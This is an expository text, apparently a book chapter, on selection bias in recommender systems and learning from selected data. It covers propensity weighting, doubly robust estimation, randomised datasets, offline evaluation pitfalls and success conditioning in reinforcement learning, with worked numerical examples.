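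*T-RECS* (2021), a simulation toolkit, describes an experiment on feedback loops. At each step, every user sees a list of the items the model expects to be most useful to them, with some others mixed in at random. The user picks one item with imperfect knowledge of its value, and an item's position on the list affects the choice. In one condition the model trains once, and in the other it retrains repeatedly on data that its own recommendations have influenced. Comparing the two conditions isolates the effect of the feedback loop.

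Chaney and colleagues found that, in simulations, the feedback loop made users' behaviour more alike than it would have been if every user had received recommendations that perfectly matched their tastes. Some convergence is harmless, since people with similar tastes should receive similar items, but they found no corresponding gain in how useful the chosen items were. The loop also increased the recommender's influence on which items people consumed overall. Because the researchers specified how the simulated users behaved, the results show that a loop can have these effects but not how large they are on a real service.

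The loop also makes new models harder to compare. Jeunen and London describe earlier work in which the old recommender acts as a confounder in offline tests, because it influenced the test data too. A new model can then look good because it resembles the old one.

Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, tested a correction for such logs on Spotify. The old system's choices may link a track's irrelevant features to the kinds of listeners who received it, and a model can learn these features as shortcuts. Their method learns a description g of each track that maximises

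(information in g about the outcome, given the listener's context) − λ (information in g about that context)

In practice, an adversary like the one in the reward-model experiments enforces the second term. The model can still use the context directly when it predicts whether the listener will play the track.

Because the log includes the context, this case is like the case of the imitator that could see the traffic signal. Felekis and colleagues assume in their theory that the log contains the confounders, but they acknowledge that Spotify's log almost certainly omits some.

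They first added an artificial shortcut to real data about videos and users. The table gives the probability that a model ranks a clicked video above an unclicked one.

| | Shortcut as in training | Shortcut assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.725 | 0.691 |
| DCCL, a method for popularity and conformity | 0.725 | 0.691 |
| Weighting with the true shortcut probabilities | 0.708 | 0.708 |
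| Felekis and colleagues' method | 0.722 | 0.721 |

DCCL (*Disentangled Causal Embedding With Contrastive Learning For Recommender System*, 2023) separates interest from conformity, as DICE does. DCCL had no effect here because the shortcut was unrelated to popularity. Weighting with the true probabilities made the model robust, but a few large weights added so much noise that its overall accuracy fell.

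Felekis and colleagues then ran an A/B test of playlist recommendations with millions of Spotify users. Their model and the existing one performed about equally on past data. In two weeks of live use, the new model raised the number of tracks streamed by 0.75 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.54 to 0.96) and minutes played by 0.50 percent, and reduced skips by 0.61 percent. These gains are modest but similar in size to those from Spotify's previous complete rebuild of the system, and are good evidence that tests on past data can miss a real improvement.

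This test compared two models and did not measure the feedback loop. Listeners streamed more, but the reported results do not show whether their choices became more or less alike. To measure the loop, a company could randomly assign users to groups and retrain one group's model on that group's clicks, while another group's model stayed fixed or learned from random recommendations. The groups would need separate logs, as in Merkov and colleagues' A/B test, and the experiment would have to last many rounds of training.

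## Learning tastes from the items users saw and chose to rate

Whether a user's opinion of an item reaches the log depends on two choices. The system chooses what to show, and the user chooses what to rate. If users find items only through the recommender, then

P(rating recorded) = P(item shown) × P(user rates it | item shown)

A listener's low opinion of a song may be missing from the data because the service never played the song, or because the listener heard it and didn't rate it. A service can record the chance that it shows an item but has to estimate the chance that a user rates it. Clicks and viewing time are easier to handle than ratings because the service can record whether the user clicked or watched each item it showed.

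### One user's missing ratings

Suppose a user would give 5 stars to 20 of the 100 items in a catalogue and 1 star to the other 80. Her true mean rating is (20 × 5 + 80 × 1)/100 = 1.8. Suppose also that the probability that she both sees an item and chooses to rate it is 0.5 if she likes the item and 0.05 if she dislikes it. On average, the log contains 10 fives and 4 ones, and their mean is 54/14, or about 3.86.

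Inverse propensity weighting gives each rating of 5 a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each rating of 1 a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. The 10 ratings of 5 then represent 20 items and the 4 ratings of 1 represent 80, so the weighted mean is again 1.8.

The result depends heavily on the small probability. An analyst can divide the weighted sum of the ratings by the number of items in the catalogue or by the total of the weights. With correct probabilities, both give 1.8. If only the probability for disliked items is wrong, they err in opposite directions. If the analyst assumes the same probability for every item, both are too high:

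| Assumed probability for disliked items | Total weight | Mean, dividing by 100 items | Mean, dividing by total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 180 | 2.60 | 1.44 |
| 0.05 (correct) | 100 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.10 | 60 | 1.40 | 2.33 |
| 0.14 (also assumed for liked items) | 100 | 3.86 | 3.86 |

The weights should add up to 100, the number of items, so a total of 180 or 60 would indicate a mistake. But the total is also 100 in the last row, where the analyst uses the overall rate of 14 ratings per 100 items for every item and so makes no correction.

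If the user never rated anything she disliked, the log would contain only fives. An analyst who knew that she rates half of her favourites could work out that she would give 5 stars to 20 items. Her ratings of the other 80 could be anything from 1 to 4, so her true mean could be anywhere between 1.8 and 4.2, and weighting cannot narrow this range.

### A test with random songs

To measure how far real ratings depart from a random sample, researchers need ratings of items that neither the user nor the recommender selected. Yahoo's internet radio service, LaunchCast, collected such ratings in August and September 2006 by asking listeners to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues describe the study in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012, first presented in 2007).

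They compared these answers with the ratings that listeners had given by choice, and estimated how likely an opinion was to appear in the ordinary log:

| Listener's opinion of the song | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the log contains it | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.063 | 0.225 |

A five-star opinion was 16 times as likely to appear as a one-star opinion. About 65 percent of listeners said their preferences affected whether they rated a song.

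Listeners' answers to another question suggest that the log was shaped both by which songs the system played and by which ones listeners chose to rate. 78 percent said they rated songs they hated "very often", compared with 37 percent for songs they felt neutral about. Yet one-star opinions were only about half as likely as three-star opinions to be logged. Listeners' ratings influence what their station plays, so they seldom hear songs they hate, which probably explains the difference.

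Marlin and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings of the random songs. Their basic model sorts listeners into groups with similar tastes and ignores why ratings are missing. Its predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average. When they added the probabilities in the table to the model, the error fell to 0.71 stars.

They had estimated those probabilities from the random ratings of 400 other listeners. When they instead let the model adjust the probabilities using the chosen ratings, it still beat the basic model, but by much less. It tended to predict two stars for nearly all the missing ratings. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl proved that different populations can produce the same selected data, and here only the random sample could be used to tell which explanation was right.

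Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, turned this comparison into a standard test. They trained each model on ratings of songs that users had chosen to rate, then tested it on other such ratings and on 54,000 ratings that 5,400 listeners gave to random songs. The basic model was best at predicting ratings of the songs users chose. On random songs, it did worse than two models that accounted for how users choose what to rate, so a researcher who had only ratings of chosen songs would have picked the wrong model.

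### Training on weighted errors

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) connects this problem to causal inference. It compares showing an item to a user with giving a drug to a patient. Every user has a potential rating for every item, as every patient has a potential response to every drug, but the log contains only a few of these ratings.

A model that predicts ratings should have a small average error over all N pairs of a user and an item:

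true loss = (1/N) Σ e(u, i)

Here e(u, i) is the error for user u and item i, such as the squared difference between the predicted and the actual rating. Let o(u, i) be 1 if the log contains the rating and 0 otherwise, and let p(u, i) be the probability that it is 1. The propensity-weighted loss is

weighted loss = (1/N) Σ o(u, i) e(u, i) / p(u, i)

Since o(u, i) equals 1 with probability p(u, i), each term has an expected value of p(u, i) × e(u, i) / p(u, i) = e(u, i). The weighted loss therefore equals the true loss on average. If the analyst uses an estimate p̂ in place of p, the expected loss is wrong by

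(1/N) Σ e(u, i) [p(u, i)/p̂(u, i) − 1]

Schnabel and colleagues demonstrated the effect of an unweighted loss using a table of film ratings for 944 users and 1,683 films. They filled in the missing ratings with a model, treated the completed table as the truth, and then revealed 5 percent of it, favouring high ratings. One set of predictions mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and another mistook the same number of four-star films for five-star films, which is a much less serious error.

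| Average error, in stars | One-star films mistaken for five | Four-star films mistaken for five |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| Revealed ratings, unweighted | 0.011 | 0.173 |
| Revealed ratings, weighted | 0.102 | 0.026 |

The unweighted average favours the worse predictions, because the table rarely reveals the one-star ratings that would expose their mistakes.

For training, they used matrix factorisation, a common method that describes each user and item by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The weighted version divides the error on each recorded rating by that rating's propensity. On random songs from the Yahoo data, weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. They also built a dataset, Coat, by asking 290 people to shop for a coat in a simulated online store with 300 coats. Each person rated 24 coats they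 had looked at and 16 chosen at random. Weighting reduced the error on the random coats from 1.20 to 1.09.

The source of the propensities may help to explain why the gain was so much larger for songs. For Yahoo, Schnabel and colleagues used Bayes' rule:

P(recorded | r stars) = P(r stars | recorded) × P(recorded) / P(r stars)

The log gives every term on the right side of the formula except P(r stars), the share of all opinions that have r stars. The estimate of this share came from 5 percent of the random ratings, about 2,700 in all. For the user with 20 favourites, the formula gives (10/14) × 0.14 / 0.2 = 0.5 for five stars, which is the correct value.

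For Coat, they predicted which ratings existed from recorded features such as the person's age and the type of coat. This method needs no random ratings, but it assumes that opinions do not affect who rates once those features are known. In the earlier documentary example, it would work if taste drove the ratings and fail if opinion did. Even with random ratings, weights that depend only on the number of stars may be too simple. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (Mansoury, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that high ratings are concentrated on popular items in four public datasets, so the chance that a rating is recorded may depend on the item as well as on the opinion. The weights also fail when hidden traits affect both exposure and opinion, as *PUID* emphasised.

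### Rare ratings and noise

A correct set of weights can still give a poor estimate if some of them are large. When each rating enters the log independently, the variance of the weighted mean is

(1/N²) Σ y² (1 − p)/p

where y is the rating. For the user with 20 favourites, this gives a standard deviation of 0.45 around the true mean of 1.8. If she rated disliked items with probability 0.005 instead of 0.05, it would be 1.28. About two thirds of such users would have no low rating in the log, and each low rating that did appear would raise the estimate by 2 stars.

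Schnabel and colleagues point out that deliberately overestimating small propensities can be better. If the analyst replaces a propensity of 0.005 with 0.05, the root mean squared error for one user falls from 1.28 to 0.76 stars. But the estimate is then 0.72 stars too low on average, and data from more users won't remove this bias.

Doubly robust estimation tries to reduce the noise without adding bias. An extra model guesses the error ê for every user and item, including those with no rating. Where a rating exists, the method uses it to correct the guesses:

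doubly robust loss = (1/N) Σ [ê + o (e − ê)/p̂]

The expected contribution of each pair is wrong by

(p/p̂ − 1) (e − ê)

This product is zero if either the propensity or the guess is correct, so the method is called doubly robust. Good guesses also reduce the variance, because the weights multiply the mistake in the guess, e − ê, instead of the whole error e.

The same formula can estimate the user's mean rating if ratings replace errors. The table compares ordinary weighting with two sets of guesses. Both predict 4 stars for the items she likes. For the items she dislikes, which she would rate 1 star, one set predicts 1.5 and the other 3.

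| | Weighting alone | Guess of 1.5 for disliked items | Guess of 3 for disliked items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected estimate, correct propensities | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Standard deviation | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Expected estimate if 0.05 is taken for 0.10 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

Good guesses from the extra model halve both the noise and the error caused by the wrong propensity, but poor guesses make both worse than with weighting alone. A guess of 3 is a likely mistake because the extra model also learns from the ratings users chose to give, few of which are low.

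Li, Zheng and Wu (2022) show in *StableDR* that the bias and variance of doubly robust methods have no upper limit when propensities are extremely small. They propose a version that limits both, even when the guesses are inaccurate. Kweon (2024) argues in *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random* that the usual models for propensities and guesses are too crude, and adds a step that calibrates both. After calibration, for example, about 5 percent of the ratings with a propensity of 0.05 should appear in the log.

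### Results on randomly shown items

The Yahoo and Coat data are small by commercial standards, and both depend on people answering a researcher's request. *KuaiRand* (2022) uses data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app that had more than 300 million daily users. Over two weeks, the app inserted randomly chosen videos into people's feeds millions of times without telling them, and recorded 12 kinds of response, including clicks and viewing time. Because the app could measure viewing without asking for a rating, the data avoid much of the bias from users' choices about what to rate.

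*ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Kuaishou engineers, compared nine methods on all three datasets. The table shows results for five of the methods on randomly shown items. For each user, the model ranked pairs of items in which the user had responded well to only one. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the model ranked that item higher, averaged over users. Guessing would score 50.

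| | Coat | Yahoo | KuaiRand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, no correction | 66.5 | 64.6 | 56.2 |
| Propensity weighting | 67.4 | 64.4 | 54.2 |
| Doubly robust | 68.4 | 64.5 | 46.6 |
| InterD | 67.9 | 67.9 | 62.5 |
| ConAlign | 68.6 | 68.4 | 63.7 |

Propensity weighting and doubly robust estimation helped on Coat, made almost no difference on Yahoo and hurt performance on KuaiRand, where the doubly robust model did worse than guessing. The lack of a gain on Yahoo does not contradict Schnabel and colleagues, because they measured how many stars the predicted ratings were off by. A model that rates every song one star too high has large errors but can still put the songs in the right order.

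InterD and ConAlign, which both learn directly from some of the random responses, do better on Yahoo and KuaiRand. KD-Debias, a recent method that uses no random data, scored 59.6 on Coat, 65.2 on Yahoo and 56.8 on KuaiRand. It did only slightly better than the uncorrected model on two datasets and clearly worse on the third. As of 2026, a modest amount of random data seems to help more than a clever correction of the ordinary log.

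ConAlign trains two connected networks, one on the ordinary log and the other on the random responses. The second network also receives the first's internal description of each user and item, and training pulls it towards the first wherever the first predicts better. The app then ranks videos by the second network's predictions. Without the pull, accuracy on songs Yahoo users chose to rate fell from 65.4 to 62.9, while accuracy on random songs hardly changed.

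It is unclear how far gains on random items carry over to live use. A random test weights every item in the catalogue equally, including the many that no sensible system would recommend to a given user. A live recommender needs to rank correctly the few items it might show. It could therefore score much better on the random test by learning to rank bad items correctly, without improving what users see.

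Zhang, Wang and colleagues report one live test, with 10 percent of Kuaishou's traffic. ConAlign raised the number of daily users by 0.069 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13), the number of videos people watched to the end by 0.28 percent, and the number of subjects in which users showed an interest by 0.10 percent. Total viewing time did not change significantly. Retention is hard to improve on a mature service, so even these small gains may be valuable to the company. But the live system used a different kind of network from the one in the table, and Kuaishou did not publish the live system's score on random videos. The test therefore shows that a method designed for random data can also work in a normal feed, but not that a higher score on random data predicts a larger live gain.

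### When an offline comparison reverses

Most researchers have no random data and compare models on held-out ratings from an ordinary log. The result of such a comparison can depend on a handful of items. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2021) gives an example with two standard models, BPR and WMF, and about 200,000 held-out ratings from the film site MovieLens. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a model places films the user liked near the top of the list.

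| | BPR | WMF |
|---|---|---|
| All films together | 0.373 | 0.369 |
| 3,445 less exposed films (99 percent of ratings) | 0.339 | 0.350 |
| 4 most exposed films (1 percent of ratings) | 0.695 | 0.418 |
| Average of the two groups, weighted by ratings | 0.343 | 0.351 |

BPR scores higher than WMF in the usual comparison, although WMF is better for all but four films. The overall score is calculated from each user's complete list, not by averaging the scores for the two groups of films, and a model that puts a very popular film at the top gets a high score for every user who liked it.

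In Simpson's paradox, a difference that holds within every group reverses when an analyst combines the groups. In a study of kidney stones, one treatment had the higher success rate for small stones (93 against 87 percent) and for large ones (73 against 69 percent), but the lower rate overall (78 against 83 percent), because doctors used it more often for large stones. The film example fits this pattern only loosely, since each model wins in one of the groups. The overall winner therefore depends on how much weight the four films deserve. A site that earned most of its income from four hits might prefer BPR, so Jadidinejad and colleagues go too far when they write that any reasonable evaluation would prefer WMF.

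Their stronger evidence comes from datasets with random items. On Yahoo, BPR again scored higher than another model on the usual test, but lower on both the weighted average of the groups and the test on random songs. They then ranked 104 models by each method and compared each ranking with the one from random items. The percentages below, calculated from their rank correlations, are the share of model pairs that were in the same order in both rankings, ignoring ties.

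| Agreement with the ranking on random items | Yahoo | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 81 | 60 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 82 | 61 |
| Weighted average of two groups | 86 | 64 |
| Less exposed items only | 86 | 75 |

Inverse propensity weighting was not significantly better than the usual test. Jadidinejad and colleagues attribute this to noise from uneven weights. Their propensity estimates were also rough, because they were based on each item's popularity and assumed to be the same for every user. The weighted average was better than both, but leaving out the most exposed items worked at least as well, and much better on the Coat dataset.

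The advantage on Yahoo also depended on how much of the ranking was evaluated. When only the top 10 or 20 songs mattered, as on many sites, the usual test, weighting and the weighted average were about equally good. The choice of test matters most when two models differ only slightly, as BPR and WMF do here.

### Simulated users

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning tries to maximise clicks over a series of recommendations. Training it on real users would expose them to many bad recommendations, so researchers often build a simulator from logged ratings. The simulator predicts every user's rating of every item, and a simulated user clicks on an item if the predicted rating is high enough. If the ratings came from a selected sample, the agent will learn to please simulated users whose tastes differ from those of real users.

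Suppose a user likes 60 percent of documentaries and 20 percent of comedies. She rates half of the documentaries she sees, whether or not she likes them. She rates comedies with probability 0.5 if she likes them and 0.05 if she does not. In the log, 60 percent of her documentary ratings and 71 percent of her comedy ratings are favourable. A simulation built from this log will predict about seven clicks for every ten comedies recommended, so an agent trained on it will recommend comedies. The real user would click on about two of the ten, compared with six of ten documentaries.

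Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2020) studied this problem with the Yahoo and Coat data in *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation*. In the Yahoo data, five-star ratings make up 24.6 percent of the ratings for items users chose to rate, but only 2.6 percent of the ratings for randomly selected items. Huang and colleagues built one simulator with ordinary matrix factorisation and another, called SOFA, with Schnabel and colleagues' weighted version. For Yahoo, the ordinary simulator's predicted ratings clustered around 3 stars and SOFA's around 2.

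The same kind of agent was trained in each simulator. Each agent recommended one item at a time for ten turns, and received a reward of 1 for a click and −2 for a skip. Both agents were then tested in a third simulator, built from random ratings, so that their results could be compared.

During training, the agent in the ordinary simulator got more clicks than the agent in SOFA. In the third simulator, the SOFA-trained agent got more clicks in most of the tests. The exception was a Yahoo test in which the agents could recommend only the ten or so randomly chosen songs that each listener had rated. With so few choices, they did about equally well.

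Huang and colleagues also varied the strength of selection in artificial data. SOFA produced the better agent when selection was strong, but its agent did worse over ten turns when selection was weak, because the noise from weighting exceeded the small bias it removed.

Earlier researchers had judged simulators by how accurately they predicted users' responses, which can be misleading. In the artificial data, the ordinary simulator predicted 85.6 percent of clicks and skips correctly, and SOFA predicted 90.1 percent. But only 8.8 percent of the true ratings were high enough for a click, so a simulator in which nobody ever clicked would have been right 91.2 percent of the time and useless for training. Judging a simulator by how well an agent trained on it performs avoids this problem. The third simulator is still limited because Huang and colleagues had to fill in most of its ratings with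 predictions to let the agents recommend any item, and they did not test the agents on real users.

SOFA assumes that every item had some chance of being rated. For an item the old system never showed, a simulator can only extrapolate from similar items and users, and weighting does not make the extrapolation more reliable. Newer systems therefore keep collecting random data. *KuaiRand* covers two weeks, but Kuaishou's feed under ConAlign now includes random videos permanently. Each time the system prepares a list, it has a small fixed chance of inserting a random video from the entire pool at a random position. Every video, including new ones, therefore has some chance of appearing, and the model keeps learning as tastes change.

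Even when every item has a positive chance of being shown, there may be very little data about any one item. If an app with ten million videos inserted 100,000 randomly chosen ones into users' feeds each day, each video would be inserted about once every hundred days. That is enough data to learn which kinds of viewers like which kinds of videos, but not to discover that one particular video is much better than similar ones.

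## Learning from successful or relabelled attempts

Engineers sometimes deliberately select an agent's training data by outcome. They record many attempts at a task, keep the successful ones, and train a policy to imitate the actions in them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls this success conditioning and notes that it is common. Developers of language models sample several answers to each question, discard the wrong ones, and fine-tune the model (train it further) on the rest. Robotics researchers do the same with attempts that an automatic detector marks as successful.

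Return-conditioned models, such as the Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021), train on every attempt, with the attempt's return as an extra input. They learn P(a | s, R), how often the recorded agent chose action a in state s when the return turned out to be R. To use such a model, an engineer enters a high return, and the agent takes the action the model predicts.

These methods are simple because they need no separate estimate of each action's value. But an outcome usually depends on luck as well as on the action:

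action → outcome ← luck

The outcome is a collider of action and luck, so keeping only good outcomes makes the two correlate, just as keeping only clicked items made interest and prominence correlate. A poor action appears among the successes only when it was lucky, and a policy that imitates the successes copies the action but can't reproduce the luck.

### The gambling example

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with one decision and three actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The first gamble gives 1 half of the time and −6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The second gamble never gives exactly 1 and averages −5. In the recorded data, the agent chose each action a third of the time.

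Suppose there are 600 trajectories (records of whole attempts), 200 for each action. A reward of 1 followed all 200 safe choices and 100 of the first gambles. A policy copied from these 300 trajectories therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average reward is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

A larger log would not help, because the gamble's share of the successes would still be a third.

The problem also can't be detected from the successes alone, because they would look the same if the first gamble always paid 1 and the agent had chosen it half as often as the safe action. A record of how often the agent tried each action would distinguish the two cases. We can then use inverse propensity weighting again, dividing each action's share of the successes by its share of the whole log. This gives 2 for the safe action, 1 for the first gamble and 0 for the second, which ranks them correctly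 by their chance of paying 1.

### Goals that a policy can reliably reach

Paster and colleagues call a goal consistently achievable if a policy that imitates the trajectories that reached it will itself reach it every time. Assuming unlimited data and a perfect fit, they prove that this is true exactly when, at every step,

P(s_t | s_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}) = P(s_t | s_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}, goal reached)

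Learning that an attempt reached the goal must not change the probability of any next state, given everything that happened before it. The goal "a reward of 1" fails this test because the first gamble wins half of the time in the whole log but every time among the attempts with reward 1. Every goal passes in a deterministic environment, where the state and action determine the next state.

An early draft of the proof considered only the latest state and action. Mengjiao Yang and colleagues found a counterexample, and the corrected theorem requires a policy that uses the whole history.

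Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, replaces each trajectory's return with a number that luck does not affect. One network sorts trajectories into groups. A second network predicts the next state from the group label and what has happened so far, and training adjusts the groups until the label no longer improves the prediction. The training objective also rewards groups that help predict actions, since otherwise putting every trajectory in one group would satisfy it. Each trajectory then receives the average return of its group. In the gambling example, each group could contain the trajectories that share an action. The groups' average returns would then be 1, −2.5 and −5, so asking for a return of 1 would select the safe action.

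In 2022, most benchmarks for offline reinforcement learning were deterministic or nearly so, which hid the problem. Paster and colleagues therefore built three tasks that involve chance. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except that it failed to block the rightmost column 20 percent of the time. Half the data came from a nearly perfect player and half from a player who only dropped pieces in that column. In a short version of the puzzle game 2048, new tiles appeared at random and making a 128 tile earned a reward of 1. The table shows the best average reward for each method, where 1 is the maximum. Conservative Q-learning is a standard offline method that estimates action values cautiously.

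| | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

A rough calculation gives a similar figure for the Decision Transformer in Connect Four. Suppose the careful player always wins, and the reckless player wins a fifth of the time and loses the rest, for an average reward of −0.6. One win in six then comes from the reckless player, so a policy copied from the wins would average 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × (−0.6) = 0.73. In the game 2048, training on all 5 million steps of the log instead of 5 percent of them did not improve the return-conditioned policy.

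### Why exact conditioning never lowers the success rate

Russo accepts that success conditioning may not find the best policy, but proves that it cannot make the original one worse at reaching the chosen kind of success. Let π₀ be the policy that produced the data. Let Q(s, a) be the probability of eventual success after taking action a in state s and then following π₀, and let V(s) be the average of Q(s, a) over the actions π₀ takes. By Bayes' rule, the share of action a among successful attempts in state s is

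π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) Q(s, a) / V(s)

An action with an above-average success rate becomes more common, and one with a below-average rate becomes rarer. If the agent uses π₊ for one decision and π₀ afterwards, its probability of success is

Σ_a π₊(a | s) Q(s, a) = Σ_a π₀(a | s) Q(s, a)² / V(s) = V(s) + Var(Q)/V(s)

The variance over π₀'s actions cannot be negative, so the switch cannot lower the probability of success. This is true in every state, so using π₊ for all decisions cannot lower it either. Randomness in the environment does not affect the argument, because Q already averages over it.

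The gain can be tiny. In Russo's example, two arms of a slot machine succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the original policy pulls each half of the time. Among the successes, their shares are also 0.495 and 0.505. Copying the successes therefore raises the success rate from 0.5 to

0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005

Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505, so success conditioning achieves 1 percent of the possible improvement. With enough data, an analyst could easily find the better arm by comparing the two arms' success rates.

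The theorem is consistent with the findings of Paster and colleagues, because Russo compares the copied policy with the policy that produced the data, while they compare it with the best policy. The gambling example shows both comparisons if success is defined as a reward of exactly 1. The success rates of the three actions are 1, 1/2 and 0, with a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/6. Conditioning on success raises the chance of a reward of 1 from 1/2 to 1/2 + (1/6)/(1/2) = 5/6. The policy loses 6 in the remaining sixth of cases, so its average reward is 5/6 × 1 − 1/6 × 6 = −0.17. That is much better than the original policy's average of −2.17 but much worse than the 1 that the safe action guarantees.

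Russo also shows that, in every state, the relative gain from switching for one decision equals a measure of how much the policy has changed:

Var(Q)/V(s)² = Σ_a π₀(a | s) [π₊(a | s)/π₀(a | s) − 1]²

For the two arms, both sides are 0.0001. For the gambling example, both are 2/3, the relative increase from 1/2 to 5/6. Engineers can calculate the right side by comparing the old and new policies, without running new trials. If the two policies are nearly the same, training has produced little improvement.

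The theorem assumes that the recorded state contains everything π₀ based its actions on. In the clinic with hidden severity, copying the decisions made for patients who recovered would reduce the share treated from 50 to 42 percent, even though treatment helps every patient.

### Choosing what counts as success

Many tasks have a range of rewards and no natural definition of success. To extend the theorem to average reward, Russo rescales each trajectory's return to lie between 0 and 1, and labels the trajectory a success with probability equal to the rescaled return. The success rate then equals the average rescaled return, so increasing the success rate also increases the average return.

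Engineers often count a trajectory as a success if its return exceeds a threshold. Russo illustrates the effect of this with a bandit that has 100 arms. One arm has an average reward of 0.9, and its rewards are usually close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards are mostly near 0 or 1. The original policy chooses among all 100 at random. The figures below are for a simplified version in which the 99 ordinary arms all have a Beta(0.5, 0.5) reward distribution.

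| What counts as success | Chance of choosing the special arm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Random label with probability equal to the reward | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 works better than the random labels because the special arm exceeds it 92 percent of the time and an ordinary arm only 30 percent. But an ordinary arm exceeds 0.99 about 6 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for the special arm. The highest threshold, 0.99, therefore favours the arms with the most variable rewards and makes the policy worse than choosing at random. It still raises the chance of a reward above 0.99, as the theorem guarantees, but that chance is no longer a good measure of what the engineers want.

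### Lucky states and lucky answers

Fortunate situations are also more common in successful trajectories than they will be when the copied policy is used. Suppose it starts to rain during half of a robot's deliveries, whatever the robot does, and the robot succeeds in 90 percent of dry deliveries and 10 percent of wet ones. Of 1,000 deliveries, 450 dry ones and 50 wet ones succeed. Rain appears in 10 percent of the training examples, but it will rain during half of the copied policy's deliveries. In general, a state's frequency in successful trajectories is proportional to how often the original policy visits it times the probability of success from there.

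Exact conditioning does not suffer from this imbalance, since it calculates the right action frequencies separately for each state. But a network trained on a limited number of examples will probably make more mistakes in the rain. Russo gives a limit on the resulting loss:

difference in success rate ≤ √(MΔ/2)

Δ measures how much worse the network predicts the actions in successful trajectories than π₊ does. M is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often π₊ visits a state to how often successful trajectories visit it. For the robot, M is at least 0.5/0.1 = 5. With M = 5 and Δ = 0.02, the limit is 0.22, compared with 0.10 for M = 1.

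Russo points out that M is 1 when transitions are deterministic, as when a language model writes an answer one word at a time. This is true for any one question, but over a set of questions, correct answers come mostly from the easy ones, and the imbalance returns. A model that answers easy questions correctly 90 percent of the time and hard ones 10 percent produces nine times as many training examples for each easy question as for each hard one. Keeping the same number of correct answers for every question would avoid this, as long as each question has some.

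A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with four options. In half of its attempts it reasons soundly and is always right, and in the other half it guesses at random. It is right 62.5 percent of the time, and a fifth of its correct answers are guesses. If it is trained on those correct answers and learns to guess a fifth of the time, it will be right on 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85 percent of new questions. This is a large improvement, but a fifth of the training examples are still guesses, and a checker that tests only final answers cannot remove them.

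### Repeating the procedure

Engineers can apply success conditioning repeatedly, collecting new attempts with each improved policy. With only one decision, the probability of an action after k rounds is proportional to π₀(a) Q(a)^k. In the gambling example, the share of gambles falls from 1/3 after one round to 1/5 after two and 1/33 after five, and the average reward rises from −0.17 to 0.30 and then 0.89. For the two nearly equal arms, the policy chooses the better one 99 percent of the time only after 230 rounds.

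Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that, under mild conditions on the task, repeating the exact update leads to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took. Štrupl and colleagues proved a similar result in 2022 for reward-weighted regression, which makes the same update. An action that the first policy never tried keeps zero probability, however good it is.

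For a single decision, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of this best policy grows at most in proportion to log(1/ε). For sequences of decisions with discounted rewards, Brun and Sun prove an upper bound proportional to (1/ε)^p, where p depends on the task. Their formula gives a p of about 98 if the discount factor is 0.9 and the best first action is worth 0.5 in the least promising state, on a scale where no state is worth more than 1. With ε = 0.1, the bound is then more than 10^98 rounds. Typical tasks may need far fewer, but this worst-case bound provides no practical assurance. Value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation with the best action in each state, needs only on the order of log(1/ε) rounds, but it requires a model of the environment.

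### Learning from failures

Failed attempts contain information that the successes lack. In the gambling example, the losses of 6 would immediately reveal what was wrong with the first gamble. Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, study training that combines imitation of successes with a comparison between a successful action a₊ and a failed action a₋ in the same state. The comparison adds a penalty

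max(0, δ − log[π(a₊ | s)/π(a₋ | s)])

The penalty disappears once the policy prefers the successful action by a margin δ. Another setting, λ, controls the weight given to imitating successes.

Sarangi and Sinha prove that, for a single decision, sufficiently large values of δ and λ make this combination at least as good as exact success conditioning, and strictly better if the actions that sometimes succeed have different success rates. But a small margin can make the policy worse. Suppose the original policy chooses the better of two actions 80 percent of the time, both sometimes fail, and training uses only the comparison with δ = 0.7. Training will reduce that 80 percent to 67 percent. In some pairs, the worse action happened to succeed and the better one to fail. These pairs keep lowering the probability of the better action even after the policy reaches the margin, when correct pairs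 no longer raise it.

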